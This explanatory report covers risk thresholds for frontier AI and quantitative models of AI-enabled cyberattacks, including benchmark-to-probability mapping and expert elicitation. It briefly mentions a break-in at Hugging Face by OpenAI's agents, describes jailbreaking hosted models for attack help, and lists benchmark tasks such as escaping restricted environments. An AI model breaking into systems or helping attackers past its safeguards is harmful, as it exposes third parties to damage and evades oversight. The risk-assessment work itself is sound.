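In principle, a developer can respond to a more dangerous model by improving its safeguards. But Campos and colleagues point out that few mitigations exist for the most serious risks, so the developer often has to treat its safeguards as fixed. It can then stay within its risk tolerance only by limiting the model's capabilities, as in the third row of the table.

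### Why the thresholds need a risk model

The formula requires the unmitigated risk and the share that safeguards remove, but a developer can observe only indicators of these, such as how many hacking problems a model solves or how often testers get past its safeguards. A risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability leads to harm, connects the indicators to the two quantities. Analysts estimate the probability of each step and how it changes as the AI model improves, which gives them the unmitigated risk at a particular score. They can then estimate how far the safeguards reduce those probabilities.

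Without a risk model, a company could still promise to add safeguards when an AI model scores 60% on a test, but it would not know whether the remaining risk was 0.1% or 10% a year. It could also easily mistake a safeguard's measured performance for the share of risk removed. Refusing 95% of dangerous requests does not necessarily remove 95% of the risk, since attackers can rephrase a request and try again.

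Campos and colleagues suggest designing some benchmarks with the risk model in mind. For example, a Delphi study could be used to decide which hacking tasks a language model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware in an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. In such a study, experts make estimates, see or discuss one another's answers, and estimate again. The tasks the experts chose would then form a benchmark. Most existing benchmarks have no such connection to a real event, so analysts have to establish one afterwards.

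Campos and colleagues give an "illustrative fictional example" of a pair of thresholds. If a model "reaches 60% on Cybench", a benchmark of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They wrote "below $500M", but the example makes sense only if they meant damage above that sum. The security level comes from RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model.

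Campos and colleagues warn in a footnote to the example that establishing such links with current practices "remains challenging" and will require better methods. They also accept in their conclusion that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. The example therefore shows only the form a justified rule would take, and provides no evidence that 60% is the right score or that level 3 is enough.

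The Cybench rule is incomplete even as an illustration, because it protects only against theft of the model. A criminal could instead jailbreak the developer's hosted model, meaning trick it into breaking its rules, and get its help with an attack. The wider framework therefore also requires KCIs for deployment, such as how easily users can jailbreak a model. A rule for cyber risk would normally need both kinds of threshold.

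For models capable of causing great harm, Campos and colleagues add KCIs for assurance processes, which would provide positive evidence that a model will not cause the harm. They reported that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. A company whose risk model required such a process would have to stop unless it could develop one in time. This rule is much stricter than those in developers' current frameworks, and it makes the accuracy of the KRI threshold very important.

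Developers would do most of this work before the final training run, so that they don't discover such a problem just before release. They can set the tolerance, build the risk models and choose the thresholds without the finished model. They can also use scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, to predict which thresholds the new model will cross. Starting early gives them time to prepare security measures and reduces the commercial pressure to relax a limit. During and after training, developers still have to measure the model's actual capabilities and look for dangers that the risk models don't cover.

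### Indicators inside and outside the company

Internal KRIs mostly measure a model's capabilities. Campos and colleagues want tests designed to give an upper bound on those capabilities, in which testers try as hard as an attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. Developers would repeat the tests at set intervals and as they used more computing power, because new tools or prompting methods can make a model more capable after training.

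External KRIs track changes outside the model, such as criminals using language models more often or better software for turning a model into an autonomous agent. These changes can alter the risk from a model even if its benchmark score stays the same. In the invented example, if twice as many criminal groups began using the 5% model, with the same chance of success, the unmitigated yearly risk would rise to almost 10%. The safeguards would then have to remove about 90% of it instead of 80%.

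Developers are not always well placed to collect this information. They can look for misuse in the records of their own services, but Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments may be better able to survey malicious groups and estimate their abilities. Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could pass the results to companies. This would help provide the outside monitoring that Stelling and colleagues found largely missing from developers' frameworks.

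External indicators are especially useful for cyber risk. Caputo and colleagues expect minor AI-enabled attacks on weak systems to precede major attacks on well-defended ones, and existing reporting systems should record many of the minor attacks. Campos and colleagues would have a serious rise in such incidents trigger new safeguards, in case the original risk model was too optimistic. For biological weapons, however, the first clear incident could be a catastrophe, so developers would have to rely more on internal tests and wider safety margins.

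### Who should set the tolerance?

A risk model can help estimate a risk, but how much risk people should have to accept is a value judgement, even when the answer is a number. Participants at an expert meeting held by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) warned that quantification can hide this judgement, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

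Campos and colleagues believe that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in aviation. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that companies have the most technical expertise, but worry that competition gives them a reason to cut corners, especially on their most capable systems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey led by Risto Uuk in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

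Regulators have not yet set a numerical risk tolerance for frontier AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published a universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk from frontier AI. In the absence of regulation, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own tolerance after consulting the public, and to justify any significant departure from the norms in other industries. A company might choose a tolerance that its current safeguards already meet, but publishing the figure would at least let others see this and object, which is harder when the tolerance is implicit.

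It is also unclear how a regulator should find out how much risk the public would accept. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying affected people or inferring their preferences from the risks they already take. The second method could be misleading here, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while the victims of an AI-enabled attack may never have used the model. A regulator could also hold a public consultation, as the OECD did on AI thresholds in 2024. *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on that consultation and on a survey that asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. Such exercises can show where opinions differ, but a public authority still has to choose between those opinions.

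### Should risk thresholds decide a release?

Koessler and colleagues write that a developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk from a new model and comparing the estimate with the threshold, or indirectly, by working out in advance which capabilities would make the risk too high and then testing the model for them. One threshold they suggest would limit how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

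They recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm people want to prevent, but it is harder to evaluate reliably. Risk estimates would therefore inform these decisions without determining them, although they could play a more direct role if they became more reliable. Aviation regulators also use calculations to support engineering judgement rather than replace it, even though they have far more data.

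One objection to deriving capability thresholds from risk estimates is that a bad estimate will produce a bad threshold. If analysts cannot reliably estimate the risk from a model they have tested, they are unlikely to do better with one that does not yet exist. Setting thresholds this way doesn't solve that problem, but it has other advantages. A developer estimating risk a week before a planned release has a strong incentive to find a low number, and a threshold fixed a year earlier is harder to adjust. Governments and independent testers can also check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold more easily than they can check a complicated estimate of harm.

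A more serious weakness is that capability thresholds can go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues criticise them for often leaving out attackers and other outside conditions, which makes it harder to justify a particular level of safeguards. A direct estimate at release could account for new criminal groups or better defences. With indirect use, developers could get much of this benefit by recalculating their capability thresholds whenever an external indicator changed significantly.

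The industry's position is fairly close to that of Koessler and colleagues. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds are most directly linked to effects on society, but considers them hard to implement because there is little historical data and AI may fail in new ways. It presents capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, which are limits on the computing power used in training. Compute is easy to measure, but a small, efficient model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum recommends using compute only as an initial filter.

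The main difference is that Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk thresholds now, while the Forum thinks they will be useful mainly once there are robust ways to estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues have the better argument, because with even a rough risk threshold, a company has to explain why it set a capability threshold where it did, and critics can check that explanation against the risk threshold.

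Participants at the OECD meeting disagreed about whether AI was ready for probabilistic limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. Some stressed that AI systems are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds. That is a good answer to the point about novelty, but it does not address the variety of uses.

### Risk tiers

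A single threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable risk, but developers may need different safeguards at several levels. Caputo and colleagues, who drew on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose risk tiers, which are categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards chosen in advance. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". In one illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm could both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm could both be unacceptable.

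The UK's nuclear regulator already uses a similar structure. Ziosi and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety regulators commonly require operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. An operator in this range must therefore keep looking for practicable improvements, whereas under a single threshold it would have no reason to reduce risk further after meeting it.

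Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical tiers where estimates are reasonably reliable, as they hope estimates of cyber risk will be. For harms that are hard to quantify, they suggest basing tiers on scenarios, with partial signs of a harm in the lower tiers and its full occurrence in the highest. They would use capability tiers only if neither approach worked. Developers would classify a model before training, based on its predicted capabilities, and again during development and after release.

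Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that a measurement error does not put a dangerous model in too low a tier. They would make the buffers larger where measurements are less precise and where the potential harm is greater. In the invented example, analysts might estimate the unmitigated cyber risk at 5% but believe it could be as high as 10%. A cautious company would then require safeguards that removed 90% of the risk, rather than the 80% that would be enough if the risk were 5%. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out such margins when they apply their capability thresholds.

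There are two main ways to connect tiers with safeguards. Under what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget, the developer can choose any combination of safeguards that lowers the risk enough. It might compare an extra filter with a refusal technique and choose the cheaper one, subject to an outside audit. This gives companies a reason to invent better safeguards, but it depends on reliable estimates of how much each reduces risk. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular measures in each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may work better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost and safety. Fixed requirements especially suit protection against the theft of model weights, since a developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

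### How benefits enter

A limit based only on harm could keep a useful model off the market because of a very small risk. The proposals therefore also account for benefits, but at different stages. Koessler and colleagues want whoever sets a risk threshold to consider both the benefits of AI and the costs of mitigation. Campos and colleagues also consider benefits when dividing the risk budget, so that a valuable capability can receive a larger share without the total increasing. Caputo and colleagues also consider benefits after a developer has assigned a model to a tier, when large benefits might justify releasing a high-risk model or applying fewer safeguards.

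Weighing benefits at this later stage could defeat the purpose of a limit. A company that has just spent heavily on a model can easily believe in the model's benefits, and people outside the company may bear most of the risk. It would be safer to weigh the benefits when setting the tolerance, before anyone has a particular product to defend.

Caputo and colleagues themselves doubt that a model's benefits can yet be compared with its harms. It is hard to predict whether a model used in medical research will help cure a disease, or to decide how much credit it should receive if it does. It is also unclear how to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms cannot be quantified. Caputo and colleagues recommend that risk tiers focus on harm until the measurements improve.

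## How is a risk scenario broken into quantities that can be estimated?

Cyber risk from AI ranges from invoice fraud to sabotage of a power grid, so no expert could sensibly put a single number on it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) instead builds risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into quantities that an expert can judge and estimates them for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. It then estimates how an AI model would change those numbers.

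### Choosing the scenarios

Each scenario specifies who attacks, what they attack and how. The team classifies attackers on RAND's scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 operation is the work of an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. An OC3 operation is comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to $1 million, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Targets come from official lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as healthcare, energy and defence. For the type of attack, the team started from seven categories in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

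Five levels of attacker, 16 sectors and seven types of attack give 560 combinations. The team first simplified these lists by combining sectors with similar weaknesses and appeal to attackers into four groups. It also replaced some attack categories with complete attacks, because a category such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages) describes only one step towards harm.

Murray and colleagues then applied four criteria, revising the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure, and scenarios that closely resembled one another. They also kept only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. Nine scenarios remained:

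| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Invoice fraud by email |
| OC2 | Organisations with valuable data | Data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding online services with traffic |
| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
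| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Organisations of interest to foreign states | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios pair a small target with a large one, as do the two sabotage scenarios. The team hoped to see from this comparison whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

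The nine are not a random sample of cyberattacks. Six involve targets chosen for their money or data, and none involves transport or the emergency services, which together form one of the team's four target groups. Because the team left out attacks where it expected AI to make little difference, the average uplift across the nine would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

### The four risk factors

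For each scenario, the team estimates four risk factors and multiplies them:

risk (loss per year) = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

This is the basic risk equation with the frequency of attacks split in two, which is useful because AI can increase attacks in two ways. In the earlier example of ransomware against clinics, the 200 attacks a year might come from 20 groups making ten attempts each. A model that saved labour could let the same groups make 15 attempts each, while one that was easy for beginners to use could bring in ten new groups. Either change would produce 300 attacks a year, but an expert would need different evidence to predict each one.

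The team measures harm in US dollars in all nine scenarios, which makes them easier to compare. This measure is least complete for the sabotage scenarios, since an attack on critical infrastructure can also kill people.

The probability of success is the most complicated of the four factors, and the team divides it further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, called tactics. Broadly, attackers prepare, get into a network, extend their control over it, and then steal data or cause damage. The team includes a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

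For each tactic, experts estimate the probability that the attacker succeeds, assuming the previous tactic succeeded. As in an event tree, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

An attack cannot begin without preparation, so in some scenarios the team gives preparation a probability of 100% and accounts for failed preparation by lowering the number of attempts. Good preparation can still raise the chances of success at later stages. The team sometimes treats the evasion of defences similarly, because a detected attacker has usually failed at some other stage, and counting both would count the same failure twice.

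Each stage of an attack in these models either succeeds or fails, although real attacks often succeed in part. A thief who wanted all of a company's files but copied only half may still have enough for blackmail. When experts disagree about the probability that such a stage succeeds, they may simply be defining success differently.

### How finely should an attack be divided?

The team decided against mapping every route through a typical company's network in detail because networks differ too much for one to represent them all, and because data about particular network designs is scarce. Experts would also have had to estimate an unmanageable number of probabilities.

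Smaller steps are easier to estimate because an expert can answer one narrow question at a time instead of weighing everything that affects a whole attack. A detailed model also shows which step is hardest for the attacker, and so where better defences would help most. It shows which uncertain estimate affects the result most, so researchers know what to study next. Benchmarks usually test narrow skills, so they are easier to match to narrow steps.

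However, Murray and colleagues warn that more detail can make a model less accurate. An expert may know roughly how often state hackers get into a type of network without knowing how they do it. A model that lists three ways in leaves out any fourth, which the expert's overall estimate would have covered. Experts may also have different attacks in mind when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could never happen.

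Small errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If an attack has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. An expert who estimated 80% for every step would put the whole attack at only 11%, less than a third of the true rate, even though each estimate looks reasonable by itself.

A more detailed model also requires more estimates from experts. The ransomware model for smaller firms had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round.

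The team's basic rule is to keep dividing a step until an expert can estimate each part and the parts cover the different ways in which AI could help. It also has several reasons to stop earlier:

- Different outcomes at the new step would send the attacker down different paths.
- The attack could succeed without the new step.
- An earlier step already accounts for the same failure.
- Choosing particular methods to model would introduce more error than a broad estimate, as often happens when there is data on how frequently attackers succeed but not on how they do it.

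The team mostly uses broad stages for the most capable attackers because their methods are often unknown. It also doesn't divide a stage that nearly always succeeds, since doing so would hardly change the result.

These rules keep the models manageable, but real attackers who meet an obstacle often try another way round. If experts consider only the single path in the model, their estimates of the attackers' chances will be too low. The broad stages reduce this problem, since an expert can allow for several methods within one estimate, but the reader cannot see whether the expert did so.

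### Setting the baseline

In the baseline, attackers may use AI only if it is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task that the team later uses to estimate uplift. For each factor, the team uses past rates where it can find them and otherwise generalises from individual cases. Its sources include government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press.

The team's working notes on ransomware against smaller firms show how much judgement this involves. To estimate the number of actors, it started with all the affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that another group supplies, and narrowed them down:

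| Who is counted | Assumed share of the previous row | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of leading ransomware suppliers | – | 700 |
| Those that are groups of about ten people | About a third, rounded down | 200 |
| Those that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both lock and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that get in by exploiting a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

Some of these figures are close to guesses. The 700 affiliates belong to only eight of the roughly 80 suppliers that the team thought were active. Its sources disagreed about how often criminals both lock and steal data. Several reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but the team used about 40%, from another source, because it was the most direct measure of this double attack. Using 83% would have roughly doubled the final answer. The team's best estimate was ten groups, with a range of one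 to 40. Readers who disagree can at least see which assumption to change.

Estimating the number of attempts was harder, since records mostly cover successful attacks. The ransomware supplier LockBit had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year, but nobody published a count of the failed attacks. Another source reported 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which the team calculated would mean about 160,000 a year for each person involved. That is plausible only if the total includes automated probing. The team therefore counts an attempt only once a group has selected a vulnerable firm and tries to get in.

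Murray and colleagues then considered how many such attempts a group of ten would have time for. They assumed that half of attacks fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and another quarter take ten:

average effort = (50% × 1) + (25% × 5) + (25% × 10) = 4.25 person-days

They rounded this up to five. Six people working full-time could then carry out six attacks a week. The team halved that to allow for delays and coordination, which gave about 150 attacks a year. A separate calculation from historical data gave 350. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

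Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would make 2,000 attempts in total. Multiplying the two lowest values gives 75, and multiplying the two highest gives 20,000. This range overstates the uncertainty, because both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Even so, the public data leave the number of attempts very uncertain before the effect of AI is considered.

The baseline may also include some effects of AI. Most of the statistics predate criminals' widespread use of AI, but a few in the ransomware example come from 2024 and 2025, when capable chatbots were easy to obtain. If AI had already increased the number of attacks, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too low. Newer incident data will make this problem worse, because analysts will have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of other changes.

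### Testing a reviewer with false numbers

One expert reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. The team acknowledges that a reviewer who starts from someone else's finished estimates may stay too close to them. The team could avoid this by having several experts build their own models and then agree on one, but that would take more resources.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They took a scenario with 12 probabilities, changed three of them and rewrote the reasons to match. They warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, but not how many or where. He objected to all three:

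| Stage | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining greater control | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

A test of one person on three errors is too small to support Murray and colleagues' conclusion that the process "works as planned", at least for cyber risk. A reviewer who caught only 37% of such errors would have about a one in 20 chance of catching all three. The warning also gave the person tested a reason to look for mistakes, which reviewers of the other scenarios did not have.

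Two of the reviewer's objections were mild, and for the second he gave no figure of his own, so it is unclear whether he was closer to 70% or 90%. The published log does not include his comments on the nine unchanged estimates. If he also found several of those a little high, his objections would be much weaker evidence of his ability to detect errors. Even a perfect result would show only that he agreed with the team, and they could both be wrong. The test does suggest that he read the estimates critically.

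### Estimating costs instead of probabilities

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make expensive stages cheap, so that many more people could carry out sophisticated attacks. They want to track the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a typical basket of goods. They based their seven categories of attack partly on Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

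To find out which stages cost most, the researchers selected 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and recruited ten security experts at Google. Each expert considered two attacks and estimated the working days and other expenses needed to repeat every stage, assuming that a Google security specialist of average skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted the time into money at $500,000 per year of work. They defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of the total resources.

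Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took about 36% of resources on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19%. One case could change an average a lot, as it did for the final stage, in which attackers carry out their aims. That stage cost $525,000 on average with the SolarWinds espionage attack of 2020 included and $16,500 without it.

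The dollar figures also depend heavily on who is attacking. Murray and colleagues suggest about $30,000 as a year's pay for a Russian cyber specialist, a small fraction of the Google rate. Each stage's share of the total cost is more reliable, because cheaper labour would reduce the cost of most stages together.

Making one stage of an attack cheaper can save an attacker no more than that stage's share of the total cost. If AI halved the cost of a stage that accounts for 36% of the total, the whole attack would cost 18% less, and a group with a fixed budget could afford about 22% more attempts. Even if that stage became free, the group could afford only about 56% more. A larger increase in attempts would require savings at other stages or new attackers attracted by the lower cost.

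Costs help explain attackers' choices, and they suit defenders, who often aim to make an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. But to turn a cost into an expected loss, an analyst still has to predict how many more attacks will follow when the cost falls. The published test of the method used success rates as a sign of where costs might fall, rather than measuring savings directly. In that test, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking exercises.

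Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because probabilities are easier to define and combine, whereas a cost has to express time, money and knowledge in one unit. They also expect probabilities to work for a wider range of risks. They still use costs to estimate how many attempts a group can make, regard the two approaches as complementary, and accept that costs may give a simpler idea of uplift. Probabilities are the better foundation for estimating yearly losses because the calculation requires them. A cost study like Google's could still improve the estimates of actors and attempts, where the baseline data is particularly weak.

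### Attacks that have never happened

A scenario with a long history is easier to estimate, but AI may also make new kinds of attack possible. Murray and colleagues included a few novel features in their scenarios and acknowledge that their selection still favours familiar ones. Experts had suggested, for example, that an AI agent might attack self-driving cars with a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The rule against unrealistic combinations adds to the bias, since an attack may be unrealistic today only because nobody with the motive has the skill. The paired scenarios partly address this, but only for attackers who already have considerable ability.

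New kinds of attack are also hard to fit into the calculation. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of actors and attempts is zero. An expert cannot estimate that AI will double or triple the attacks, because any multiple of zero is zero. The expert has to estimate an absolute number instead, with no past rate as a guide. Murray and colleagues think that threats nobody has yet imagined would need an entirely different method.

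The team justifies leaving out new kinds of attack by saying that it was looking only 12 months ahead, and that they would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk in that period. But all nine scenarios assume human attackers, so none covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened seven months after the team published its risk models. One incident doesn't show that new kinds of attack account for much of the total loss, but it shows that they can appear within the 12 months the team considered.

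## How is a benchmark score turned into a probability?

The baseline models give the chance that each step of an attack succeeds without help from AI. Murray and colleagues ask experts to use benchmark scores to estimate the chance with help. Each expert imagines an AI model that can solve a benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimates how often attackers using it would succeed at the step. The expert repeats this for about five levels of difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them.

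### Choosing an indicator

Some other sources provide more direct evidence of uplift than benchmarks. An uplift study compares how well two groups do a task, one with access to an AI model and one without. In red-teaming, experts try to get a model to behave harmfully, and incident reports record cases in which AI contributed to real harm. Murray and colleagues consider uplift studies and red-teaming the most comprehensive, but both are expensive, and their results apply to one model that soon goes out of date. Incident reports involving AI are still too scarce for this kind of analysis and may provide little information about new models.

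A benchmark is cheap to run on every new model. It can also include tasks that no model can solve yet, so experts can use it to estimate the risk from future models, whereas an uplift study can only test existing ones. Some uplift studies would also be impossible in practice. Murray and colleagues give the example of a study in which the most capable state hackers attack espionage targets.

A suitable benchmark must be unsaturated, meaning even the best models score well below the maximum. Researchers must accept it as a meaningful measure, which the team judges from its citations and its use on prominent leaderboards. Its tasks must also resemble the step in the risk model, and specialists check this before anyone makes an estimate. For practical reasons, the team wanted a fairly small number of realistic tasks that it could rank by difficulty, with a fixed scoring rule. Some benchmarks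 use another AI model to mark the answers, and replacing that model would make old and new scores impossible to compare.

The team considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. Most of the others used multiple-choice questions or had an AI mark the answers. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them, and the model has to detect, exploit or repair each one. The team generally used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems.

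Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, although the invoice fraud scenario depends on it. For such steps, experts had to use a model's hacking ability to guess how well it would write a deceptive email. A model could easily be much better at one than the other. A benchmark can also quickly stop meeting the requirement that it be unsaturated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55%.

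Each risk factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks, even where both are relevant. If experts had to consider both together, with five levels of performance on each, they would face 25 combinations for every factor.

### From tasks to a curve

The researchers first rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty. In Cybench, a natural measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve each task. This measure is imperfect because a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult, and the fastest team may not be typical.

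BountyBench has no equally reliable measure, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks in four ways. The model scored each task's difficulty, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. The team combined the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in every list and adds them up. A cybersecurity expert independently ranked some of the tasks, and the team reports a high correlation between the expert and automated rankings.

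The team then samples about five tasks at regular intervals along the ranking. If two of them test similar skills, it swaps one for a neighbouring task that tests something different. For each sampled task, an expert estimates how likely attackers with full access to a language model would be to succeed at a given step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten, and the expert assumes the model usually fails at anything harder.

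The expert is supposed to consider what else a model that can solve the task could probably do. For example, a model that can escape from a restricted programming environment might also be good at hiding malicious code. The same procedure works for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per success, except that the expert estimates quantities instead of probabilities. The team skips any probability with a baseline of at least 85%, because AI has little room to raise it.

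Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.30 without AI. The experts estimate that this would rise to 0.45 if task B were the hardest a model could solve, and to 0.60 if the harder task C were. An analyst can then estimate the probability for a model halfway between B and C:

probability = 0.45 + ½ × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.525

This is 1.75 times the baseline, so the whole attack would also become 1.75 times as likely to succeed if nothing else changed.

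The result depends on whether "halfway" is measured by rank or by time. Suppose the fastest human team needed 40 minutes for B and 240 minutes for C, and a task midway between them in the ranking took 100 minutes. A model that could solve tasks up to that one would be halfway from B to C by rank but only 30% of the way by time. Using time would give a probability of 0.495 instead of 0.525. The difference is small here but would be larger if the experts' estimates rose steeply between the two tasks. Disagreements among the experts usually matter much more.

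### Does solving a hard task imply solving the easier ones?

The method assumes that a model that can solve a task can also solve every easier one. Without this assumption, the hardest task a model can solve would not be enough to describe its ability, and experts would have to consider different combinations of successes and failures.

For Cybench, the assumption seems roughly right. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites a test of five models by the US and UK government AI institutes. Each model always solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 32 minutes. The models solved only a few of the harder tasks, and less reliably. But a model could still fail up to three of the easier tasks, and one of those might be the most relevant to a particular attack.

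Different models also solve tasks in different orders, so an analyst has to approximate when placing a real model on the curve. In the later study, Murray and colleagues treated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench as equivalent to solving tasks up to Labyrinth Linguist. Two models could get the same score even if one was good at cryptography and the other at attacking websites, and the method would give both the same probability of success at every step that uses Cybench.

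### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues collect the estimates with the IDEA protocol, a form of Delphi study that researchers have also used in environmental risk assessment and political science. The letters stand for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the risk model and background evidence, then makes estimates alone and explains them in writing.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their answers, concentrating on the largest disagreements.
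3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second, private estimate and may change the first or keep it.
4. **Aggregate.** The analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

The experts do not have to reach a consensus. The discussion is there to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and someone who remains unconvinced can keep an unusual estimate. To reduce overconfidence, the protocol asks four questions about each value, in this order:

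1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within your range?

For the step in the invented example, an expert might answer 0.35, 0.65, 0.45 and 80%. Thinking about the extremes first should make the expert less likely to settle on one number and draw a narrow range around it. The range describes the expert's uncertainty about the average success rate, not the variation in success between attacks, which could be far larger.

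Domain experts may not be used to thinking in probabilities, so the team gives them advice on forecasting and simple practice exercises. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

### The Cybench pilot

Murray and colleagues first tried the method in a pilot published in March 2025. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to break into the systems of an S&P 500 company, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts considered only whether the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware, assuming the phishing had worked and the group had access to the language model's full abilities. The baseline probability of 25% came from professional forecasters in a separate study.

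The team invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. The team later excluded two of the seven who had answered everything because they had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each of five tasks. They spent half of that time reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it, and the rest making a second estimate.

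The published second estimates give these averages:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Exploiting a memory flaw in a network program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Getting round filters on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Escaping from a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
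| Defeating a web application's firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The two groups gave almost the same estimate for the easiest task but were 34 percentage points apart on the hardest. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such difficult problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that the exercises were isolated puzzles, while developing real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively. The experts largely agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about how much that would help a real criminal.

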